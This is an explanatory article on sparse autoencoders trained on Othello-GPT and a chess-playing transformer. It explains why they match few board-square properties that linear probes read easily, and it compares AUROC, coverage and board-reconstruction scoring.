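# Why sparse autoencoders trained on Othello and chess models recover few board squares

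## The game models, the linear probes and the sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network to try to split them into parts a person can understand. The training uses no labels. Most of this work concerns language models, where it is hard to judge whether an autoencoder has found the right parts because nobody knows what they are. Board games make this easier to test. A transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained only on lists of Othello or chess moves represents the board in its activations, and a simple classifier trained with labels can read each square from them with more than 99% accuracy.

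When a sparse autoencoder is trained on the same activations, many of its units respond to legal moves, discs that have just flipped, lines of discs or moves made earlier in the game. Most states of individual squares have no unit of their own. This could be due to the autoencoders or to the way researchers score them. It could also be that the model does not work in single squares, in which case one unit per square state may be the wrong thing to expect.

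### Othello, and one small position

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Columns are labelled a to h from left to right, and rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first.

A player may place a disc only on an empty square where it flanks at least one opposing disc. A disc flanks opposing discs when they form an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another disc of the mover's colour. All the flanked discs, in every direction, then flip to the mover's colour. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, players must move if they can flank a disc and forfeit the turn if they cannot. A filled square stays filled, but its disc can change colour many times.

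The diagram shows a position from early in the example opening in the Othello primer *Rules and notation*. Black plays f5, which traps the white disc on e5 between f5 and the black disc on d5, so e5 turns black. White replies f6, which traps e5 diagonally between f6 and the white disc on d4, so e5 turns white again. It is now Black's move. B and W mark the discs, and × marks a square where Black may play.

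| | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | × | | | |
| **4** | × | W | B | | |
| **5** | | B | W | B | |
| **6** | | | × | W | |
| **7** | | | | × | |

After the moves "f5, f6", the disc on e5 has changed colour twice, although neither player placed a disc there. The move list doesn't record these changes directly, so the only way to learn the colour of e5 is to work through the flips. Whether a move is legal depends on several squares together. Black may now play e6 because e6 is empty, e5 is white and e4 is black. If any of those facts were different, that line of squares would no longer make the move legal.

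### Othello-GPT and its chess counterpart

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, the model that nearly all of this research uses. It is a transformer with 8 layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. It takes the list of moves so far and predicts the next one. For each move, the network keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The input does not specify that the board is a grid, that c4 is next to c5, or that discs have colours.

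The training set consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves. Strategy plays no part in these games, so the model can do no better than spread its prediction over the legal moves. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model. The error rate was still only 0.02%. (Their set-up is the mirror image of the one above, so their openings are c5, d6, e3 and f4 instead of c4, d3, e6 and f5, but the game is the same.) A version trained on only about 112,000 championship games did much worse, with 5.17% illegal predictions. "Othello-GPT" below means the model trained on random games.

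The model follows the rules very well but not perfectly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had it generate 1,000 full games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 were legal throughout. That is about one illegal move in 500, or 0.2%. Li and colleagues found a lower rate, 0.01%, partly because they looked only at the model's likeliest move, whereas sampling sometimes picks an unlikely one.

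The chess model comes from Karvonen (2024), *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. It has 8 layers and 512 dimensions, the same as the Othello model, but was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. It reads and predicts games in ordinary chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters. Karvonen reports two rates of legal moves, 99.6% and, in a separate test on 5,000 positions, 99.8%; later papers quote 99.8%. Memorisation is again an unlikely explanation, because by the tenth turn none of 100 sampled games from the model matched a game in the training data.

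In human games, unlike random ones, people play to win and differ in skill, so predicting the next move well takes more than knowing which moves are legal. Karvonen could tell from the 8-layer model's activations whether the players were rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for an untrained copy of the network. The chess model's residual stream therefore holds a good deal of information besides the positions of the pieces.

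### Reading the board with a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that can do nothing more than take weighted sums. For one square of the Othello board it computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(W x),$$

where $x$ is the 512-number vector from the residual stream after some layer and $W$ holds three rows of 512 weights, one row per state of the square. Each row is a direction in activation space. The probe measures how far $x$ points along each of the three directions, and the softmax turns the three results into probabilities. A program that replays the game supplies the true state of the square as the label. The experimenter fits $W$ to these labels, leaves the game model itself unchanged, and then tests the probe on new games. The colour of a disc is not a linear function of the move list, so if so weak a classifier succeeds, the model must have done most of the work.

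Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the probes performed poorly. Their error rate was at least 20% at every layer, compared with 27 to 29% for probes on an untrained network. A more powerful probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, and the researchers concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

The labels had kept the linear probes' accuracy low. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each square as mine, theirs or empty, relative to the player about to move. Their linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy with the old labels and 99.6% with the new ones. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model and got similar accuracies of 75.8%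 and 99.5%.

The size of the gap can be explained with some algebra. Let $s$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is theirs, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc is the product $s \cdot t$, with +1 for black. For example, the white disc on e5 in the diagram is "theirs" when Black is to move and would be "mine" if it were White's turn. No weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ gives that product in all four cases, so a linear probe cannot read the colour from a model that stores $s$ and $t$ along separate directions. The probe can still detect empty squares, because emptiness does not depend on whose turn it is. About 53% of squares are empty in the data of Li and colleagues. A probe that identified all of those and guessed black or white at random for the rest would score about 76.5%, which is close to what both groups measured.

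Hazineh and colleagues point out that a model might encode discs relative to the player to move because the same computation then works for Black and White. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move distinguishes only between a player's own discs and the opponent's. Turns do not strictly alternate, because a player with no legal move must pass, so Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, took the player-relative labels from a replay of each game instead of counting moves.

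Linear probes read the board more accurately from deeper layers. In the model of Hazineh and colleagues, the probe reached 90.8% after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% after the sixth. The most recent measurement, by Cao and colleagues on 1,000 held-out games, gives 0.9940, 0.9948 and 0.9943 at layers 5, 6 and 7. They count layers from zero, so their layer 5 is what others call the sixth layer. Most of the later autoencoders take their activations from this layer.

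Other training runs and models have given similar results. Baldwin retrained the network on 5 million games and got probe accuracy above 97% from the fifth layer on. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models of different designs, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. In chess, where a square has 13 possible states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side), Karvonen's probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the 8-layer model, against 75.0% in an untrained copy.

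If a linear probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but the model may not rely on it in that form. Nanda and colleagues did, however, change the predicted moves by adding probe directions to the residual stream.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe learns the direction for "e5 is theirs" from labels for e5, but a sparse autoencoder has to find its directions without labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, which takes in one activation vector $x$ and processes it in two steps.

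The encoder comes first:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector $b_d$ from $x$ and takes one weighted sum of the result for each row of the matrix $W_e$, much as a probe would. It then adds an offset from $b_e$ to each sum, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Each place in the resulting list of numbers is a feature, and the number there is that feature's activation on this input. The length of the list is the width of the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues used widths of 4,096 and 8,192, which are 8 and 16 times the 512 dimensions of the residual stream.

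The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by the feature's activation, sums the results and adds $b_d$ back.

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

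The first term is the distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the experimenter chooses. Without the penalty, thousands of features could reconstruct the 512 numbers in infinitely many ways, and individual features would have no reason to be meaningful. The penalty increases the loss in proportion to each activation, so training moves towards solutions in which most features stay at zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of $W_d$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match.

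The aim is a low L0, the average number of active features per input. Training cannot minimise this count directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. Training therefore uses the L1 penalty instead. This penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it also pushes active features below the values that would best reconstruct $x$. Karvonen and colleagues measured this shrinkage and found reconstructions at about 0.98 of their proper scale in chess but only about 0.80 in Othello.

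Researchers hoped for a dictionary whose features would represent the state of each square. With three possible states for each of 64 squares, there are 192 possible statements about an Othello board, of which 64 are true at any moment. In the position above, seen from Black's side, e4, d5 and f5 are mine, d4, e5 and f6 are theirs, and the other 58 squares are empty. A dictionary of 4,096 features has more than enough room for all 192 statements. But the loss contains no term for squares, so any set of directions that rebuilds the activations equally well with less total activation will score better than the square features, whatever those directions represent.

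### Measures that need no labels

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by L0 together with one or two measures of how much the reconstruction preserves. Variance explained compares the leftover error with the natural spread of the activations, summed over the 512 coordinates $d$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_d \text{Var}[(x-\hat{x})_d]}{\sum_d \text{Var}[x_d]}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, up to a constant offset. Some directions with little variance may matter a great deal to the model's output, however, so a further measure, loss recovered, looks at the predictions themselves. The experimenter runs the game model three times: once untouched, once with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and once with zeros in place of $x$. Each run gives a cross-entropy $H$, the usual measure of error in predicting the next token, and

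$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{clean}} - H_0}.$$

A score of 1 means the model predicts as well from the reconstruction as from its own activations, and a score of 0 means it predicts only as well as it would from zeros. The score can fall below 0 if the reconstruction makes the predictions worse than zeros would. The score means little without L0, because activations are easier to reconstruct with more active features. When Cao and colleagues trained eight types of autoencoder at their default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808.

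None of these measures uses the board, so an autoencoder could do well on all of them without a single feature that tracks a square. Karvonen and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. Their dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered. Only coverage and board reconstruction, which compare the features with the real board, showed that the wider dictionaries were better.

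These scores are possible because researchers can list in advance the features they hope to find in a game model. Karvonen and colleagues define a board-state property as a function that takes a board and returns 1 or 0, for instance "there is a knight on f3". Leaving out empty squares, they list 128 such properties for Othello discs and 768 for chess pieces, and a program can compute the true value of each one at every move. Nobody can write such a list for English text. Artificial data built from known features would also allow such scores, but the experimenter chooses those features, whereas a game model learns its own. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list depends on people's preconceptions about the game. A feature that accurately tracks something the model uses does not raise the score if nobody thought to list it.

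## The first count found nine of 180 board-state properties

Earlier work on language models had shown that sparse autoencoders find features people can interpret. In 2024 Robert Huben, who posts on LessWrong as Robert_AIZI, tested whether they would also find features he had named beforehand, in this case the states of the squares. Nine of his autoencoder's features each matched one of the 180 properties that his probes could read. Later runs raised the count to 33.

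### The model and its probes

Huben did not yet have the original Othello-GPT, so he trained his own network of the same size and design. He used 640,000 random games, about a thirtieth of the 20 million in the original training set. His network predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for Li and colleagues' model. Huben attributed the difference to the shorter training. The error rate had been falling along a regular curve, and he estimated that it would have reached 0.01% with a few more orders of magnitude of data.

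He then trained one linear probe per square on the residual stream after layer 6, with the labels mine, theirs and empty. He used 100,000 games and left out the first and last few turns, where probes do worse. The probes misclassified 10% of squares, compared with 0.5% for the best probes of Hazineh and colleagues. The error is probably higher because the weaker network represents the board less cleanly. A shortage of labelled games probably isn't the cause, since the probes that Nanda and colleagues trained converged after around 100,000 samples.

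To compare a probe with an autoencoder feature, Huben needed one score for each property. A probe has three directions per square, say $a$ for theirs, $b$ for mine and $c$ for empty, and it might seem enough to measure how far the activation vector $x$ points along $a$. But the softmax depends only on the differences between the three. If we add any vector $v$ to all of them, the predicted probability stays the same:

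$$\frac{e^{(a+v)\cdot x}}{e^{(a+v)\cdot x}+e^{(b+v)\cdot x}+e^{(c+v)\cdot x}}=\frac{e^{a\cdot x}}{e^{a\cdot x}+e^{b\cdot x}+e^{c\cdot x}}$$

The direction $a$ could therefore contain an arbitrary part unrelated to the square. Huben instead used $a-\tfrac{1}{2}(b+c)$, which cancels any such $v$. This direction measures how much more strongly $x$ points towards "theirs" than towards the average of the other two states.

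Huben graded each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen position where the property holds gets a higher score than a randomly chosen position where it does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Of the 192 probe directions, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 were for the four central squares, with three states each. These squares are never empty, and their discs can change colour from the first move onwards. Huben suggested that the model might handle them differently. He dropped them from the comparison, which left the 180 properties that his own probes classified with an AUROC above 0.9. He used the same value, which he called semi-arbitrary, as the threshold for a high-accuracy classifier.

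### Nine matches at layer 6

The autoencoder had 1,024 features, twice the 512 dimensions of the residual stream. Huben trained it for four passes over layer 6 activations from 100,000 games. He chose an L1 penalty weight of 0.077 after trying many values. Only a narrow range worked, and outside it the autoencoders explained none of the variance or had no active features.

Huben's autoencoder had tied weights, meaning the encoder matrix $W_e$ was the transpose of the decoder matrix $W_d$. A tied autoencoder has to detect each feature along the same direction it uses to rebuild the activations. Untied weights allow the two directions to differ. This helps when features overlap, because the encoder can tilt a feature's detecting direction away from neighbouring features so that they don't trigger it by mistake. Huben's autoencoder also left out the decoder bias, the constant vector $b_d$ in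 the standard formula.

On held-out games, about 122 features (12%) were active at a time, a count known as the L0, and the reconstruction left 17% of the variance unexplained. Huben was content with that level of activity. If the autoencoder had worked exactly as hoped, 64 features would have been active in every position, one for the state of each square, plus some others, and an L0 of 122 is high enough to allow that.

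Only nine features had an AUROC above 0.9 for any board-state property, and all nine separated empty squares from occupied ones. The best feature for disc colour tracked a corner and scored 0.86, and the best one for a square away from the corners scored 0.828. A few of the remaining features responded to other things, such as a line of white discs, but Huben could not interpret the vast majority.

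The nine that passed were also the easy cases. A square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the move list. A corner is nearly as simple, because its disc can't be flanked and never flips, so its colour depends only on who played there. Finding the colour of any other square requires working through the flips, as with e5 in the example position. Huben pointed out that the features have access only to the residual stream, not to the move list. Even so, the matches give little sign that the autoencoder had isolated the part of the board that takes real computation to track.

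Huben also matched each of the 192 probe directions to the autoencoder feature closest to it in direction, and found cosine similarities of around 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). This is far above chance. The best of 1,024 random directions in 512 dimensions would reach only about 0.14, though the realistic figure is somewhat higher because activations don't spread evenly over all the dimensions.

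He argued that 0.6 is enough for a feature to be an almost perfect classifier. It can be, but it depends on the rest of the feature's direction. Let $p$ be the probe direction and $q$ a direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. A feature with a cosine of 0.6 to the probe then has the direction $w = 0.6p + 0.8q$, and its encoder computes

$$w\cdot x = 0.6\,(p\cdot x) + 0.8\,(q\cdot x).$$

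The feature follows the square well if $q\cdot x$ hardly changes from one position to the next. If $q\cdot x$ changes a lot, other information obscures the signal from the square, and the low AUROC scores suggest that this was usually the case. For instance, if the directions of three squares were at right angles, a feature that pointed equally along all three would have a cosine of 0.58 with each and would classify each square poorly.

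### Ten seeds

A single training run might have missed features by chance, so Huben trained the autoencoder ten times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights and the order of the data. For each run, he recorded which squares had a feature with an AUROC above 0.9.

Across runs, most matches were in the inner ring, the twelve squares around the central four, and the corners also did well. Corners were the only squares where a feature passed 0.9 for the colour of the disc, and this happened only in some of the runs after the first. The repeated pattern shows that something about the data or the model makes certain squares easier to learn, rather than each run finding an arbitrary handful.

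Huben had two guesses about the inner ring. Players can move there from the start of the game, and what happens there strongly affects which other moves are possible. He did not test either guess, or whether these squares account for more of the variance in the residual stream.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, also trained autoencoders from ten random seeds, on an Othello model with the same dimensions as Huben's. They accepted any feature with an AUROC above 0.7, kept the top 50 from each seed, and counted how often each square appeared. Corners and edges dominated in the first layer, and squares near the centre became more prominent in layers 2 and 4. They took the pattern's stability across seeds as evidence that the autoencoders find meaningful features, and it agrees with Huben's finding that some squares appear repeatedly. But a feature with an AUROC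 of 0.7 incorrectly ranks three in ten pairs of positions with and without the property, and a tally of the 50 best features doesn't measure how many properties have no good feature, so their results don't contradict the low count.

### Earlier layers and untied weights

Readers of Huben's post proposed two changes, and he tried both. One was to train on an earlier layer. A reader who was training autoencoders of 512 to 1,024 features on the original Othello-GPT had rarely seen simple features for a square being mine, theirs or empty in the later layers. The middle layers had more of them, including some for squares outside the inner ring. Features in the later layers tended to represent several nearby squares in particular states. The reader suggested that this was because the model only has to represent which moves are legal by the last layer, so the states of individual squares matter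 less and may take up less of the activation vector.

When Huben trained autoencoders on the earlier layers of his own model, layers 2 and 3 gave the best results. At layer 3 he found up to 30 features above the threshold, more than three times as many as at layer 6. They were still unevenly spread, with all but one in the inner ring or along the edge of the board and the other in the ring of 20 squares between them.

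Probes follow the opposite pattern, becoming more accurate with depth. Another participant in the discussion, who had worked on causal tests of the board representation, said that the model mostly uses the board-state directions in its middle layers, even though probes read them better in later layers. A probe can read a square even if the square accounts for little of the activation vector, whereas the L1 penalty makes an autoencoder more likely to give a square its own feature when the square accounts for a substantial part of the vector. This would explain why the two methods peak at different depths, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

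The other proposal was to untie the weights. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who had trained similar autoencoders, worried that tied weights and the missing decoder bias had made Huben's autoencoders worse. Huben then ran an untied version. He reported in a follow-up that it was slightly better, mainly in layers 2 to 4, but the middle ring was still missing. After these runs he revised the count from nine to 33 of the 180 properties.

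The figures of 30 and 33 come from successive runs. Huben reported the 30 before he agreed to try untied weights, so the autoencoder in that run almost certainly had tied weights. Most of the improvement came from moving to an earlier layer, and untying the weights added only a little.

The figure of 33 also needs correcting. Quaisley (2024), in *Research Report*, reran Huben's method at layer 3 with untied weights and a decoder bias, and noted that Huben had counted features rather than distinct properties, so two features that both tracked "f5 is empty" would add two to his total. Quaisley's own autoencoder, trained with the same L1 penalty, had 35 features above the threshold, but they covered only 29 properties. If duplicates were equally common in Huben's run, his 33 features would cover about 27 properties, or 15% of the 180.

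| Autoencoder | Layer | Weights | Features above 0.9 | Different properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huben, original | 6 | tied | 9 | at most 9 |
| Huben, earlier layer | 3 | tied | up to 30 | at most 30 |
| Huben, revised total | earlier than 6 | untied | 33 | at most 33 |
| Quaisley, rerun | 3 | untied | 35 | 29 |

Quaisley also trained an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty, and it matched only one property. The L1 penalty was therefore responsible for nearly all the matches, although most properties still had no matching feature.

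### Was the model too weak, or the autoencoder undertrained?

One reader suggested that a model that plays an illegal move one time in 20 may not have a clean representation of the board, and asked Huben to repeat the test on the model of Li and colleagues. Huben agreed that clearer features should be easier for an autoencoder to pick up. But his probes had found the properties in the weaker model, so he thought it was worth knowing that the autoencoder could not match the probes there. He also asked whether large language models would count as sufficiently trained by the same standard. If autoencoders only worked on models that had almost perfectly mastered their task, that would limit their use.

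Andy Arditi gave a better answer. He had been in a group, part of a research training programme under Neel Nanda, that trained autoencoders on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT with several dictionary sizes and L1 penalty strengths. Arditi wrote that their results were extremely similar to Huben's, and another participant called them "similar-ish". The group had not written up the work, and Arditi felt Huben's post had made that unnecessary, so he gave no count. This evidence is thin, but it comes from a model with an error rate 500 times lower, so the weak model is unlikely to explain the low count at layer 6. It doesn't show how many matches a better model would give at layer 3.

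The objection about training is harder to dismiss. To choose the penalty, Huben had run a sweep in which each autoencoder trained on the data once. The final autoencoder trained on it four times and had clearly less unexplained variance for its level of activity than any in the sweep. One reader took this as a sign that the autoencoders were still substantially undertrained, and suggested 10 or even 100 times as much data. Huben listed training on more data as a next step. Quaisley's rerun used the same 100,000 games and four passes, so it didn't test whether more training would help.

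Huben agreed with readers that larger dictionaries were worth trying. He expected little from a technique for reviving dead features (ones that never activate) because only 0.2% of his were dead. Bloom thought 122 active features might be too many and asked how well the model predicted moves from the reconstruction. Huben had not tested that, so it is unclear whether the missing 17% of the variance mattered for choosing legal moves.

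### What the count licenses

Bloom's main objection, which would apply even to a perfectly trained autoencoder, was that he saw no strong reason to expect one feature per square. The model may compute with other quantities that together determine the state of a square. Researchers did not understand the circuits in Othello-GPT well enough to say what a successful autoencoder should find. "You don't get to pick the ontology", as Bloom put it, meaning that the experimenter doesn't decide which concepts the model uses. He thought legal moves were the only clear case where researchers should expect a feature. He added that the L1 penalty would push an autoencoder towards features for combinations of properties even if the model represented each property separately.

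Bloom also thought Huben had claimed too much. Huben had warned in his original summary that current autoencoders may miss a large majority of the interesting features in a language model. Bloom replied that Othello-GPT was not understood well enough for anyone to call the result a failure. Huben answered that he had meant the "may" seriously and was offering a single demonstration. He later reworded the summary. He also accepted that the penalty might favour combinations and said someone should test this.

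Huben still defended his main point, which was that an autoencoder can find interpretable features and yet miss a set of directions that people could read. A model might contain one set of concepts that people understand and another that they do not, and the autoencoder might find interpretable features but miss the first set. Anyone who relied on the autoencoder would then overlook an easily understood description of the model. Huben said he wanted to show by example that this can happen.

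His data support this claim despite Bloom's objection. The probes establish that the directions exist, and even after the revisions more than 80% of them had no matching feature. This is true whether or not the model computes with single squares. But if the model's own units are lines of discs or legal moves, an autoencoder that returned those would be working correctly, and the count of 33 would measure how far the model's concepts differ from those of a person looking at the board. The count alone cannot show whether the autoencoder failed or the model uses different concepts.

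Later researchers have interpreted the same number differently. Cao and colleagues cite Huben's report among the studies in which autoencoders recover the board, though the report found this for only a minority of squares. In the post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen cites it for the low total and questions the test. Huben had looked for a single feature that is accurate about a square whenever the model is tracking it. Karvonen and his colleagues also accepted features that are reliable when they fire, even if each fires in only some of the positions where the property holds.

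## How a feature is scored against a square

Huben's scoring method and the one devised by Karvonen and his colleagues can lead to opposite conclusions about the same dictionary. A dictionary may have hardly any features that track a single square and still let someone rebuild nearly the whole board from its active features. Both results can be correct, because the first concerns individual features and the second concerns all of them together.

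### Matching by AUROC

If $x^+$ is a random position where a property holds and $x^-$ one where it does not, the AUROC that Huben used to match a feature $f$ to the property is

$$P\big[f(x^+) > f(x^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big[f(x^+) = f(x^-)\big].$$

The second term matters for sparse autoencoders because most features are zero in most positions, so ties are common. Suppose a feature never fires when the property is false, and fires in a share $r$ of the positions where it is true. Its AUROC is then $r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)$, or $(1+r)/2$. Even with no false positives, the feature has to fire in more than 80% of the positions where the property is true to pass Huben's threshold of 0.9.

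Many plausible features would fail this test. A combination feature might fire only when e6 is empty, e5 is theirs and e4 is mine, as in the example position after f5 and f6. Whenever it fires, e5 is theirs. But it stays at zero in many other positions where e5 is theirs, because e6 is filled or e4 has changed colour.

### Coverage

Karvonen and colleagues turn each feature into an on/off signal before they score it. Feature $i$ counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it reaches:

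$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

They try ten values of the threshold $t$, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The threshold matters because features often become more specific at higher activations. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen gives an example from a chess dictionary. A black bishop is on g4 79% of the time when the feature is active at all, and 98% of the time when its activation is above half the maximum measured over 256,000 tokens.

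An on/off signal has a precision and a recall for each property. Precision is the share of the positions where the feature is on in which the property holds. Recall is the share of the positions where the property holds in which the feature is on. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It is close to 1 only if both are. Coverage takes the F1 of the best single feature for each property $g$ and averages these over the set of properties $\mathcal{G}$:

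$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Every property counts equally towards the average, however common it is. In slides about the work, Karvonen and colleagues give a chess example in which the best feature for a white pawn on b6 has an F1 of 0.99 and the best for a black queen on h7 has 0.23.

The formula lets each property use its own threshold. The accompanying text instead describes a sweep over $t$ that keeps the best coverage score for the whole dictionary, and Cao and colleagues also define coverage with one threshold for all properties. Using separate thresholds can raise the score but not lower it. The difference is probably small, since the best threshold was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

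### Board reconstruction

The second score uses many features at once. Karvonen and colleagues begin with 1,000 training games and look for every pair of a feature and a property in which the feature predicts the property with a precision of at least 0.95. They label the feature with that property, and a feature can have several labels or none. On new games, the labels of the active features give a predicted board:

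$$\mathcal{P}_g(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for any feature } i \text{ labelled with } g, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Recall plays no part in the labelling. The researchers then compare the predicted board with the real board $b(x)$ and average the F1 over the positions in the test set:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}} \max_t F_1\big(\mathcal{P}(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

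The example position has six discs, three mine and three theirs. Suppose the active features predict five correctly but label f5, which is mine, as theirs. Five of the six predictions are then correct, so precision is 5/6. Those five cover all but one of the six true properties, so recall is also 5/6, and the F1 for this board is 0.83.

Karvonen drew on psychology to justify accepting features with low recall. Chess experts remember realistic positions very well but not randomly placed pieces, which suggests that they store meaningful patterns rather than 64 separate squares. A model might do the same. He describes the 0.95 cut-off as arbitrary.

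The rule is stricter than it may appear, because a single active feature is enough to add a disc, and if that feature is wrong, no number of correct ones can remove the mistake. The labels must also work on 1,000 games that weren't used to choose them. With 8,192 features and 128 properties, there are more than a million possible pairs, and a feature that fires only a few times can reach 0.95 by luck. Cao and colleagues guard against this by requiring a feature to fire in at least ten positions before labeling it. They also pool all squares and positions into one F1 instead of averaging board by board, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

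### One property under all three scores

Suppose that in 100 positions, d3 is mine in 40, theirs in 40 and empty in 20. Suppose also that the dictionary has four features for the property "d3 is mine", each of which fires in a different 10 of the 40 positions where d3 is mine and nowhere else.

Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/40, or 0.25. Its F1 is $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40$, and its AUROC is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. None would therefore count as a match under Huben's test, and the property would contribute only 0.40 to coverage. In every position where d3 is mine, however, one of the four features is active, and none is active anywhere else. All four have enough precision to receive the label, so together they recover the property perfectly.

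Compare this with a feature that fires equally in all 100 positions. It contains no information about d3, and its AUROC is 0.5. But its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.40, the share of positions where the property holds, so its F1 is 0.57. In general, if a property holds in a share $p$ of positions, such a feature scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Coverage would therefore rate the useless feature above each of the four precise ones. A feature with no false positives scores higher than one that is always on only if its recall exceeds $p$.

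A feature for "d3 is occupied" fires in 80 positions. The disc is mine in half of those, so for "d3 is mine" the feature has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. It would score equally well for "d3 is theirs". A dictionary could therefore score two-thirds of the maximum on both properties without any information about the disc's colour.

| Features in the dictionary | Best AUROC | Best single F1 | F1 from all labelled features |
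|---|---|---|---|
| One that fires exactly when d3 is mine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four that each fire in a different quarter of those positions | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| One that fires when d3 is occupied | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One that always fires | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 |

The last two rows score zero on reconstruction because neither feature reaches the required precision. This requirement makes it much harder for trivial features to get a high reconstruction score than a middling coverage score. The two measures also differ on real data. For the chess property that a checking move is available, Karvonen and colleagues found a best F1 of 0.54 for any single feature but a reconstruction score of 0.27, because few features predicted the property with 95% precision.

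### The Othello results

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on the Othello model, all on the residual stream after the sixth layer. The table gives their best scores on disc positions. It includes scores for autoencoders trained on a copy of the model with random weights, to check how well the method does when the model has learned no board.

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
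|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, randomly initialised model | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoders, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best autoencoder comes close to the probes on reconstruction but is far behind on coverage. In their appendix, Karvonen and colleagues attribute the equivalent gap in chess to the many features that are precise about a configuration of several squares, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Like the four features in the example, these lower coverage because none is a good classifier for one square, but they can all contribute to the rebuilt board.

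The scores for the random model show how high a dictionary can score on each measure when the model has learned nothing. A reconstruction score of 0.08 is about what a dictionary would get by recognising only the latest move. The disc just played always belongs to the opponent of the player to move, so a feature for the token f5 predicts "f5 is theirs" with perfect precision. If a board has $n$ discs and the features recover only that one, the F1 is $2/(n+1)$, which averages a little over 0.08 across a full game. Karvonen and colleagues found many features that only reflected the presence of certain tokens, but they don't say whether these account for the random model's scores.

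The low baseline shows that labelling doesn't account for most of the 0.95. Board reconstruction relies on labels, because the researchers use the real board to decide which properties each feature predicts. They label the random model's features in the same way, and its input contains the same moves, but reconstruction mostly fails. The trained model must therefore have computed the colours of the discs before the autoencoder received its activations.

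Even with a score of 0.95, a person would need the list of labels to read the board from the features, and Karvonen notes that his group did not measure how interpretable the labelled features were. After finishing the paper, he applied the same two measures to individual neurons in the model's sixth layer. They scored surprisingly well, so some of the board can be read from single neurons without an autoencoder, although the autoencoders were better at reconstruction.

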